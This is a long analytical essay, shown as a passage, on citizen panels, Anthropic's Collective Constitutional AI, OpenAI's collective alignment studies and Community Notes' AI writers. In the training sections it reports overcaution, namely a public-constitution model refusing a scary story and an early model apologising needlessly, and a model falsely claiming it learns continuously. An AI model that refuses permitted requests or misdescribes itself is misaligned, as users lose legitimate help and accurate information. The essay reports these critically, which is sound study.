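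Some people value consultation even without such a commitment. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that consulting the public can align AI with society's expectations, ease anxiety and boost adoption. He may be right, but the companies also want higher adoption, and a consultation can achieve it while leaving every decision to them. Landemore praises Meta's forums as proof that deliberation works at scale, but complains in *Noema* that those on AI were one-off pilots "measuring sentiment", and wants Meta to turn them into a standing institution.

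### From advice to binding decisions

Citizens' panels on AI can draw on plenty of experience from other fields. DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on citizens' assemblies, counts more than 1,000 deliberative assemblies worldwide, but calls them slow, resource-intensive and hard to scale. The authority of panels varies widely, and existing and proposed ones can be arranged by what happens to their conclusions.

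| Authority | What happens to the panel's conclusions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The company uses what it likes | Meta's forums on generative AI |
| Advice to a public body | Officials receive recommendations and decide | The European Commission's panel of about 150 citizens |
| Advice before a public vote | Voters accept or reject a proposal | Ireland's assembly on abortion, before the 2018 referendum |
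| Conditional rule | A company must comply if it wants a particular benefit | Frazier's proposed council, described below |
| Binding decision | Law or the company's charter obliges it to comply | A citizens' assembly in place of OpenAI's appointed board members, as Landemore and Tasioulas have proposed |

Citizens' panels can give public bodies specific advice. Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression recommended a digital services regulator and an ombudsperson's office, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. But such recommendations are not binding by themselves. In the same essay series, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam draw a similar lesson from online participation schemes, which can attract a lot of activity but have no real influence unless an institution has committed to acting on them.

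Panels with more authority also need better preparation. A weekend panel's misunderstanding does little harm if the company only takes note of the panel's views, but it becomes a rule if the company must follow them. One way to limit this danger is to give panels authority only over questions they can answer well. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and could later review whether institutions had acted legitimately.

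### Frazier's council of 100 citizens

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a US People's AI Constitution Council. Its 100 randomly selected citizens would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI and on the written constitutions that developers use to train their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI systems, would probably play a central part in preparing the briefing.

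The council would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI laboratories, non-profit organisations, universities and members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI would check each submission for missing parts and undue risks, and test how models trained on it behaved. The chosen constitutions would stay in force for two years, after which a new council could keep, amend or replace them. If the technology changed sooner, CAISI could reconvene the council and suggest amendments.

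The federal government would enforce the constitutions through its purchasing. To qualify for the relevant contracts, a company would have to offer a model that followed one of the three. No law would require this, but Frazier expects that few laboratories would give up such lucrative business. He also expects large firms and other customers to prefer models that meet the same standard.

This would give a citizens' panel leverage over companies without requiring a law on how every model must behave. But if a company trained one model for the government and another for everyone else, the panel would have little effect on the chatbots the public uses. Frazier accepts that developers could keep offering models trained to different standards. His argument therefore depends on how far private customers would follow the government's lead, a market prediction that nobody has tested.

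A second difficulty is that the laboratories would probably write many of the candidates. If each large laboratory submitted its existing constitution and the council chose three of those, very little might change. The public route partly guards against this, although 100,000 signatures is a high threshold for a group without money or an existing network. Still, 100 newcomers could compare finished documents more easily than they could draft one, and they could see test results for each before deciding.

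The voting rule would also make a large difference. If each member cast three votes and the three most popular documents won, 51 members who agreed could choose all three. Under a proportional rule, such as the single transferable vote, any 26 members who agreed could secure one of the three. A proportional rule would suit the scheme better, since several constitutions are presumably meant to accommodate more than one outlook.

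CAISI would help to brief the council, screen its options, test the models and propose amendments, but it would not choose the constitutions. Meta influenced its forums through much the same kinds of work. A federal agency answers to the administration in power, so the council would need independent advisers, or at least the right to call its own witnesses. Frazier calls the proposal a brief sketch and acknowledges that its details may have fatal flaws.

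### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore's proposal concerns how fast companies should develop the most advanced models. She has argued for citizen involvement in AI for some years, and *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an earlier case for choosing citizens by lot. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models, and the heads of rival companies publicly agreed. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, replied that such agreement would not stop the AI race, because each laboratory and each government fears that its rivals will carry on.

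They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

Suppose, for illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to a laboratory, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and holding back while another laboratory races is worth 0. If q is the probability that all the others hold back, the laboratory does better by holding back only if 4q is greater than 3, so q must be above 75%. If it has five rivals and gives each an independent 90% chance of holding back, q is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so it races even though it would prefer a shared slowdown.

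On this view, the remedy is assurance, which Landemore and Tang say requires verification that every party is keeping to the agreed pace and a witness they all believe. Evaluators inside the laboratories could supply much of the verification. The witness would be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of laboratories and governments.

The argument fails if the race is not a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player gains most by racing while the others hold back, so better assurance that they will hold back would only confirm that racing was safe. *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (Eunews, 2026) recounts discouraging official reactions. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, his adviser David Sacks told the laboratories that they were free to slow down on their own, and China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and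 "vicious competition". These statements could reflect mistrust, which a credible witness might reduce. They could equally mean that the governments do not think a slowdown is worth having, in which case the race is not a stag hunt.

Ordinary citizens probably could not act as witnesses to something so technical, either. They could not inspect a training run themselves, so their testimony would be only as reliable as that of the evaluators who advised them. They could more plausibly decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what evidence should trigger a slowdown. Evaluators could then report whether that evidence had appeared.

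Speed is another obstacle, and Landemore addresses it in a separate plan for a global AI constitution. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult people around the world and produce a draft within months. People from different countries would then test and revise the draft through online deliberation. Local and national assemblies would follow if time allowed, ending in a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the text. Landemore concedes that the users of a few chatbots don't represent humanity, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. But that correction took a very long time, and she proposes starting with chatbots because time may be short.

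The resulting constitution would not be legally enforceable. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke even though no court can enforce it. She admits that many signatories violate the declaration daily. States that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to preferential supplies of chips, but the threat over chips would do little to sway the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones.

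Both Frazier's council and the assembly on pace are still proposals. Efforts to create a permanent global assembly suggest that even setting one up takes years. In a piece published by Democracy Without Borders, Landemore described plans to launch one at a United Nations summit in September 2024. In March 2025, Patel and Wilson reported in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were setting one up, with climate as its first subject. In September 2026, Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring citizen deliberation into international AI governance, was still designing community assemblies.

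## Turning public votes into model behaviour

A group's decision about how a chatbot should behave has no effect until somebody turns it into text or data that a developer can train on. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed accounts of trying this. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies how public input can shape AI, to train a model on principles that about a thousand Americans had voted on. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they believe it was the first language model fine-tuned on collectively sourced principles. OpenAI later took the opposite approach, showing people particular answers and inferring rules from their reactions.

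At the time, Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, relied on a constitution that the company's employees had compiled, partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Claude's Constitution* describes that constitution as unfinished and probably not the best possible. The experiment tested what would change if the public supplied the principles instead.

### Collecting statements with Polis

Polis is open-source software for finding out what a large group thinks. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements and can submit their own for others to vote on. In this experiment, they could not discuss the statements with one another, so the process was mostly aggregation, although Anthropic describes it as deliberation.

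A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, leaving out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Each participant had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. That is about 38 votes each, but Huang and colleagues report an average of 34, perhaps because they calculated it before removing invalid participants.

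The researchers started the vote with 21 "seed" statements because people in pilot runs without examples had often proposed things outside the project's scope. Seven of the seeds came from Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, since mainly the first few voters would have seen them. But at least nine of the 21 reappear in the same or similar words in the final public constitution, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's text. The principle "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive" is identical in both documents. Participants might have proposed the same ideas unprompted, but some of the overlap between the two constitutions was already in the seeds.

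Moderation removed about three quarters of the statements, leaving 275, before anyone calculated a result. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the experiment, the Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, using criteria the two organisations had agreed beforehand. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly worded or technically infeasible, and reworded others where it could.

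Some of the removals were substantive. The moderators dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. An AI agent that can send email could make such a report, so moderators might well keep the same statement today. They also removed a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. A constitution that guides a model's answers cannot decide who may use the model, so participants could not influence that question through Polis.

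### Group-aware consensus

A simple majority vote would have let a large group overrule a small one on every statement. The researchers instead used group-aware consensus (GAC), a measure that Small and colleagues had defined for Polis in 2021. Software first places each participant on a two-dimensional map according to how they voted, so that people who voted alike are close together. It then divides the map into clusters, which serve as the opinion groups. In this experiment there were two. The score for a statement s is

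GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), multiplied over all opinion groups g,

where P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with the statement. A score of 1 means that everyone in every group agrees, and a score of 0 means that nobody in at least one group does.

Suppose one group has 900 members, 95% of whom agree with a statement, and the other has 100 members, 40% of whom agree. Overall support is (855 + 40)/1,000, or 89.5%, which would win any ordinary vote. But the GAC is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, below the experiment's effective cut-off of 0.723, so the statement would fail.

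With two groups, a statement reaches 0.723 if about 85% of each group agrees. If everyone in one group agrees, 72.3% of the other is enough. A "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree", because the formula uses only the share who agree. If the software had found three groups and 85% of each had agreed, the score would have been 0.61 and the statement would have failed.

The formula protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough from everyone else to form their own cluster. For example, 1,000 participants might include 50 blind people, split evenly between two groups of 500. If all 50 reject a statement that everyone else accepts, 95% of each group still agrees, the GAC is 0.90, and the statement easily passes.

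The scores are also estimates, because the average participant voted on at most about one in seven of the 275 statements. A typical statement received about 139 votes. If 40 of those came from the smaller group and 85% of them were "agree", the margin of error on that percentage would be about 11 points either way. The median GAC was 0.70, very close to the cut-off, so whether some statements got in probably depended on chance.

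Participants agreed on most statements. For the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public participation in AI could transcend partisan divides. That seems too hopeful, because many of the statements were very general. Few people would object to an AI that is "respectful" or has good qualities, however they interpret those words. The researchers give two examples of divisive statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty first. They had written both themselves as seed statements.

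### From statements to a constitution

The researchers set the cut-off of 0.723 by counting 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and taking the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They feared that a text of very different length or density might not work with training methods they had not adapted for it. The cut-off therefore didn't reflect a view about how much agreement a rule should have, and a longer Anthropic constitution would have let in less popular statements.

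Three people then merged similar statements by hand, working independently before settling their differences by consensus. For example, they combined a statement against racist or sexist remarks with two others about racism and discrimination. Anthropic says it is unsure about this step. Keeping the repeats would have better preserved the majority's priorities, but participants saw only some of the statements, so several may have proposed the same idea without knowing it was already on the list.

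Finally, the researchers reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers, which is the form that Anthropic's training method uses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This rewording can weaken a prohibition. For example, participants approved a statement that the AI should never give information unless it is very confident that the information is valid. The resulting principle only favours whichever answer is less likely to give information without that confidence. If both answers are full of confident guesses, the training still rewards one of them.

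Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the 75 public principles alongside the company's 58. About half the concepts overlap. The public principles put more emphasis on objectivity, balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of them describe what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

Anthropic's constitution has principles against giving medical, legal or financial advice, and four about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The public constitution covers neither subject. The researchers included seed statements on professional advice and on non-Western perspectives, but these presumably did not reach the cut-off. The American voters had little reason to put non-Western users first, though a model trained on their choices could end up serving those users.

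The public principles sometimes conflict. One favours the answer most likely to follow the conversation "without filter", while another rules out answers that help with unlawful acts. Participants voted on each statement separately and did not say which should take priority. Huang and colleagues left these trade-offs to the model and acknowledge that such decisions need much more human input.

### Training on the public's principles

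Anthropic trained two models of the same size as Claude Instant, a small, inexpensive version of Claude. One used the public constitution and the other, the baseline, used Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the original training data, the number of training steps and the random seeds, so the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the constitutions.

As usual in constitutional training, a model rather than a human rater applied the principles to choose between answers. The researchers gave no principle extra weight. If each of the 75 principles was equally likely to be used, the one against "scary" answers counted as much as the one against answers that threatened humanity.

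The constitution was only one influence on the result. Both models also learned from the same human ratings of helpfulness, which the public had no part in. Early versions of both gave too much weight to harmlessness. One of them answered "hey" by apologising for its previous inappropriate and harmful responses. Anthropic fixed the problem by reducing the weight of the harmlessness data, guided by human evaluations. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, but it meant that staff decided how strongly the constitution would influence the model.

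The choice of training prompts also limited the constitution's influence. The researchers used the same prompts for both models and later called this a likely mistake, because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of them. A principle about disability, for example, has little effect on training if it applies to none of the prompts.

Anthropic also doubts that the team could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the method. A citizens' panel that wanted to check a company's work by repeating the training would need the same kind of help, as well as the company's computing power.

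### How the two models differed

The table shows the main scores. Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, summarises how often human raters preferred one model to another. Claude Instant 1.2 is the reference point, with a score of zero.

| Test | Model trained on public constitution | Model trained on Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU), correct | 72.3% | 72.4% |
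| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm, Elo (labels conflict) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The public's principles evidently did not make the model less capable. The last row is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues label it inconsistently. They call it "Harmfulness" in their table, which would make the baseline the more harmful model, but harmlessness in the text, which would make the baseline safer. They then conclude from the same numbers that people found the baseline slightly more helpful, which is a different quality.

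The gap may not be real, and it is safest to assume that raters could hardly tell the two models apart. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point gap means that raters would prefer the higher-scoring model in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the difference only just statistically significant, but they collected 500 comparisons for each pair of models, and with that many, one model would have to win about 54.4% for the result to be significant at the 5% level. This check is rough because the scores also draw on comparisons with Claude Instant, but Anthropic's own account also reports no significant differences.

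The clearest difference was in social bias. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) gives a model too little information to answer a question and checks whether it relies on a stereotype. For example, a question might mention a young person and an old person and ask which is forgetful. The public model had lower bias scores on all nine dimensions tested, including age, religion and disability. Anthropic calls the difference clear but small. It was relatively large for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility.

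On a test of political opinions, the public model, whose constitution was written by Americans, gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans of every political leaning, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, probably because its principles require impartiality, whereas people answering a survey usually pick an option. The public apparently wanted a neutral assistant, which is different from one that shares its views. Both models' answers were still closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives.

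The lower bias scores may partly reflect the same habit, since a model that declines to guess does well on BBQ. It is also unclear how much of the difference came from the public's values, because Anthropic trained only one model on each constitution. A third model, trained on a reworded version of Anthropic's text, would have shown how much rewording alone changes the scores.

### When a model follows a rule badly

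None of these tests measured whether the public model followed the public constitution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer examples instead. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the baseline declined to take a view. This fits the public's preference for answers grounded in facts. But two of the researchers wrote the questions to bring out differences, so the examples cannot show how often the models differed in ordinary use.

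Some of them also show a model following a rule in a way that the rule's supporters probably did not intend. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, apparently because of the principle favouring the least scary answer. People who voted for that principle may have wanted a chatbot that does not menace its users, but probably few of them wanted it to refuse requests for scary stories.

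Another principle favours answers that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied enthusiastically that it was designed to learn continuously. The baseline model answered, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training and did not change with new experiences. The public constitution contains repeated instructions to be truthful, but the principle about learning from mistakes seems to have encouraged a misleading claim.

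Huang and colleagues also asked the public model whether it agreed with the principle against giving information without high confidence, and they count its answer as agreement. The answer begins with an endorsement of accuracy, followed by a warning that withholding information because of low confidence could limit transparency, which is closer to an argument against the principle. Even clear agreement would be weak evidence of how the model behaves. A better test would give it questions it could not answer reliably and count how often it guessed.

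Huang and colleagues suggest that future participants could see examples of model behaviour before voting, or judge specific cases, to make abstract principles clearer. OpenAI's studies took roughly that approach.

### From rankings to rules at OpenAI

OpenAI had used public input on a small scale before. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, reports that pilot studies with around 1,000 people directly informed some changes to the Model Spec, though OpenAI did not yet consider the participants broadly representative.

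OpenAI's August 2025 survey covered about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 invented prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI generated three of the answers to represent different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model.

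To compare these rankings with its written rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI built a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model that ranks the same four answers according to those rules. The main results use GPT-5 Thinking. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about the limits of speech, such as political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

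If the 80% counts pairs of answers, as is common when comparing rankings, guessing would have scored 50%. The figure covers only how the ranker applied the text of the Model Spec, so it would be the same even if ChatGPT ignored the Model Spec entirely. OpenAI had also previously trained the ranker on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the text.

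OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed amendments to the Model Spec. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted amendments. The ranker then applied each draft, and OpenAI selected the drafts that brought the ranker's output closer to the participants' rankings. In the human-led method, a researcher read the responses as a whole and wrote the proposals. A model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or did not address each proposal.

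The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to take account of indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher cannot read the explanations of a million people, so OpenAI expects the human-led method to work less well as the number of participants grows. The automated method can handle more people, but its results depend on which model does the ranking. OpenAI also acknowledges that a largely automated process may lack legitimacy because people find it harder to understand.

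The proposals then went to internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy, planned product changes and practical constraints. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news item from a company that sells access to AI models, lists the main outcomes:

- OpenAI adopted a clarification that the model may produce political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic.
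- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support among participants, because of the risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale.
- It deferred a change to allow erotica for consenting adults, which participants also supported, until it had done more research and product development.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument on tailored political content. Someone who ranks four answers to one prompt sees one persuasive message, and cannot judge what happens when a campaign generates a different message for every voter. But OpenAI could have explained this danger to the participants and asked them again, as a Deliberative Poll would. Instead, the company set the rule itself, perhaps assuming that participants would have agreed if they had known more.

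OpenAI did not ask participants to approve the final wording of any proposal, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. Checking would have been fairly easy, since hundreds of the same people came back for a later study.

### Criteria that people write themselves

A ranking shows which answer someone prefers but not why, so in the same data collection OpenAI also asked people what a good answer should contain. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the results as a dataset in *CoVal*. After ranking the answers to a prompt, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own, which only they rated. The researchers used language models to filter out unclear or irrelevant material, leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

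The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral commentary, while others wanted the answer to discuss patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. A shorter "core" version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. For this prompt, the core criteria include a neutral tone and a mention of the effects on gender equality. A language model merged the criteria, with human review. The result may be a sensible compromise, but the participants did not negotiate it, and Hitzig and colleagues note that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

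In the full version, the score of an answer a is

S(a) = Σ rᵢ · nᵢ^(1/4) ÷ the highest achievable total,

where the sum covers the criteria that the answer meets, rᵢ is the average rating of criterion i, and nᵢ is the number of people who rated it. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, but with steeply diminishing returns. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points. One that a single person writes and rates at 10 also contributes 10. One enthusiast can therefore count as much as 16 moderate supporters, which is almost the opposite of how group-aware consensus treats a lone opinion.

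To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Of these, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. This is to be expected, because combining rankings averages out much of the disagreement between individuals.

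On the *original* answers, however, the full scores matched the crowd's order for only 61% of pairs, and the core scores for 58%, even though participants had seen those answers before writing their criteria. The Model Spec Ranker's figure was much higher, at 80%, but OpenAI may have calculated it differently, or the ranker may have relied on preferences it learned in training. People may also react to features of an answer, such as its tone, that they do not think to write down as criteria. If so, even carefully written rules will omit part of what a group wants.

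Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal as a tool for diagnosis and research and warn against making a high score the goal, because a model trained to maximise it might learn to write long answers that address every criterion superficially. They also used CoVal to score several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. A version that complies more often with harmful requests scored lowest, so the crowd's criteria at least broadly favour safety.

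### Where staff make the decisions

Company staff and their partners made important choices at every stage of both projects.

| Stage | Anthropic's experiment | OpenAI's studies |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Chose the US population and the screening questions | Set the entry criteria, including reading English |
| Material | Wrote the seeds; chose Polis over a similar platform, All Our Ideas, shortly before launch | Selected the prompts and generated the answers |
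| Filtering | Removed or reworded statements | Used models to remove unusable prompts and criteria |
| Combining views | Chose the consensus formula and cut-off, and gave principles equal weight | Focused on preferences shared across the crowd; chose the scoring formula |
| Wording | Merged statements and rewrote them as instructions | Drafted amendments, with or without a model, and revised them during review |
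| Approval | Settled the final list themselves | Adopted, deferred or refused each proposal |
| Training | Chose the prompts and the weight of the harmlessness data | Decide how and when to train models on the revised text |
| Testing | Chose tests that did not measure adherence | Chose the model that interprets the Model Spec |

Many of these choices were unavoidable, and some, such as merging three statements about racism, probably changed little. The moderation of statements, the weight given to the harmlessness data and OpenAI's internal review could change much more, because each could override something participants wanted.

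Publishing the data lets outsiders challenge some of these decisions. Anthropic released the votes and the code used to process them, so anyone can recalculate the constitution with a different cut-off or number of opinion groups. OpenAI also released its participants' responses. Outsiders cannot rerun Anthropic's training or OpenAI's internal review in the same way, and the companies had most control at those stages.

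### Whether a public constitution governs any deployed model

Neither company's work resulted in a publicly written constitution governing a model that people use. Anthropic's public model was a research model that the company compared with Claude but did not present as a replacement. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* describes the work as a pilot. Such a model may still exist in 2026, since a smaller developer could have released one without attracting much attention.

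The public has influenced the written standard for OpenAI's released models, but the company's staff control it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one of several sources of revisions.

The structure of the Model Spec limits this influence further. The Spec contains hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, and defaults, which they can. In its 2025 study, OpenAI said the higher a rule stood in this hierarchy, the less likely it was to adopt a public proposal to change it. The public therefore has the best chance of changing defaults, which users can already override by asking. Changing a default still affects the many people who never alter it, but does little to constrain OpenAI.

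The approved text does not fully determine what a model does. OpenAI aims to write the Model Spec up to three months ahead of current behaviour, so training may lag behind it. Training also sometimes accidentally teaches a model behaviour that conflicts with the rules, and it cannot cover every situation that users will create. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

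In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the document's rules as possible with a few examples each. The company believes the results show real improvement over successive models, though it attributes a small part of the gain to testing older models against newer rules. Anthropic's experiment lacked this kind of measurement, but OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests. A citizens' panel could write its own tests alongside its rules. Residents setting rules for a council chatbot, for instance, could draft fifty questions about parking fines, say which answers they would accept, and ask the council to publish how often the chatbot passed.

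## Crowds that rate individual outputs

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets volunteers decide whether an explanatory note appears under a public post. No manager at X approves individual notes, so the volunteers' verdict takes effect directly, unlike the public votes that Anthropic and OpenAI collected. Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes, but only human volunteers rate them. The volunteers now deal with both AI-written notes and AI-generated pictures and videos in the posts.

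### From a post to a displayed note

X, then called Twitter, launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), contributors need an account that has been active for six months, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules. They start as raters, gaining points when their rating of a note matches its eventual status and losing points when it does not. Once they have five points, they may write notes. The points system rewards careful rating, but it also rewards guessing how others will rate.

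A note follows this path:

1. A contributor sees a post that seems misleading, or other users request a note on it.
2. A contributor or an AI writer proposes a note, normally with a link to a source. At this stage only contributors can see it.
3. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and may tick reasons for their rating.
4. An algorithm turns the ratings into a score. The note keeps the status "needs more ratings" unless the score is high enough for "helpful" or low enough for "not helpful".
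5. X displays a helpful note under the post for everyone to see. The status can change for two weeks and then locks.

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi et al., 2025) reports that the algorithm does not consider a note until it has at least five ratings. In practice, a note needs about ten to be classed as helpful.

### The bridging model

The pilot version displayed whichever note had the most helpful ratings. Contributors tended to approve of notes by people on their own political side, so X adopted a bridging algorithm instead. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core formula, which predicts how rater u will rate note n:

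r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall mean, or how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater intercept, i_u, is higher for more generous raters. The rater factor, f_u, and the note factor, f_n, place the rater and the note on the same scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two viewpoints match and negative when they clash. The note intercept, i_n, is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and it serves as the note's helpfulness score.

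The software uses only the ratings, with no data on anyone's politics, and looks for the values that best reproduce them. The rater factor still ends up close to a left–right scale because that is the main way raters differ. In 2024 a note needed a score above 0.4 to be displayed, according to *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024). X often revises its rules, so this figure may have changed.

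Suppose, for example, that μ is 0.30, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and the rater factor is +1 for raters on the right and −1 for those on the left. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0.

| | Helpful ratings, right | Helpful ratings, left | Overall | Note factor | Score (i_n) | Above 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 76 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 79% | 0.40 | 0.25 | No |
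| Note B | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 75% | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |

For note A, the model has to satisfy 0.30 + i_n + f_n = 0.95 on the right and 0.30 + i_n − f_n = 0.15 on the left, which gives a score of 0.25. Note B has the same support on both sides, so its factor is zero and its score is 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45. Note A fails even though it is more popular overall, and another thousand right-leaning raters who liked it at the same rate would not raise its score. But like the consensus formula in Polis, the model does not protect a minority whose members are spread across both sides.

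The real algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, with more effect when a note has few ratings. For a note with equal support on both sides, the score is roughly d × n/(n + λ), where d is the score without the pull, n is the number of ratings and λ is the strength of the pull. If λ is 2, note B would score 0.375 with ten ratings and 0.41 with twenty. A good note can therefore fail because too few people rated it.

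### How AI systems write notes

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the AI writers in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. All six work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are evaluating their own product, although the algorithm and rating data are public. Most of their measurements cover 28 days in June 2026.

Anyone can apply to run an AI writer. A new writer first has to pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes, which test whether the links work, whether the notes are abusive, and whether they address the post without adding opinions. Of 65 accounts that began this trial, 32 went on to submit notes for rating, and 19 of those are still active.

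X then limits how many notes each writer can submit based on the writer's hit rate, which is the share of its notes that become helpful minus the share that become unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers average about 1.4% on a comparable measure, which would allow an AI writer five notes a day.

AI writers choose posts from feeds that X compiles. X bases these feeds on users' requests for notes and on other signs of doubt, such as people asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether a post is true. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day and the largest about 24,000. Only writers with a good record can use the larger feeds.

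The most productive AI writer is SpaceXAI's own Community Writer, which must use the same public interface as its competitors and has the same limits. One model picks posts likely to get a helpful note, two versions of Grok research and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. During the 28 days, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The Community Writer selected about 117,000 of them for a closer look, drafted notes for about 77,000 and submitted notes on 8,981. Of those posts, 946 ended up with a note that raters found helpful.

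Volunteers therefore decide what X displays, but they see only the drafts that models select. People can still write notes on posts the models pass over, but nobody reviews the tens of thousands of rejected drafts, some of which may have been accurate and useful.

### How raters judge AI-written notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer on X's live Community Notes platform from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to gather evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a note was needed and to write it. Both researchers are at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but they are not entirely independent of X. They had written the 2025 design paper with three members of the Community Notes team, whom they thank in this paper for discussions.

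The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Raters judged 13.07% of the AI notes helpful, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. The median time to be judged helpful was 7.4 hours for AI notes and 5.9 hours for human notes, though that difference could be due to chance. But only 1.12% of the AI notes were judged unhelpful, compared with 4.13% of the human notes.

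Individual ratings were more favourable to the AI. The table shows the average percentage of raters who called a note helpful.

| Raters' leaning | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
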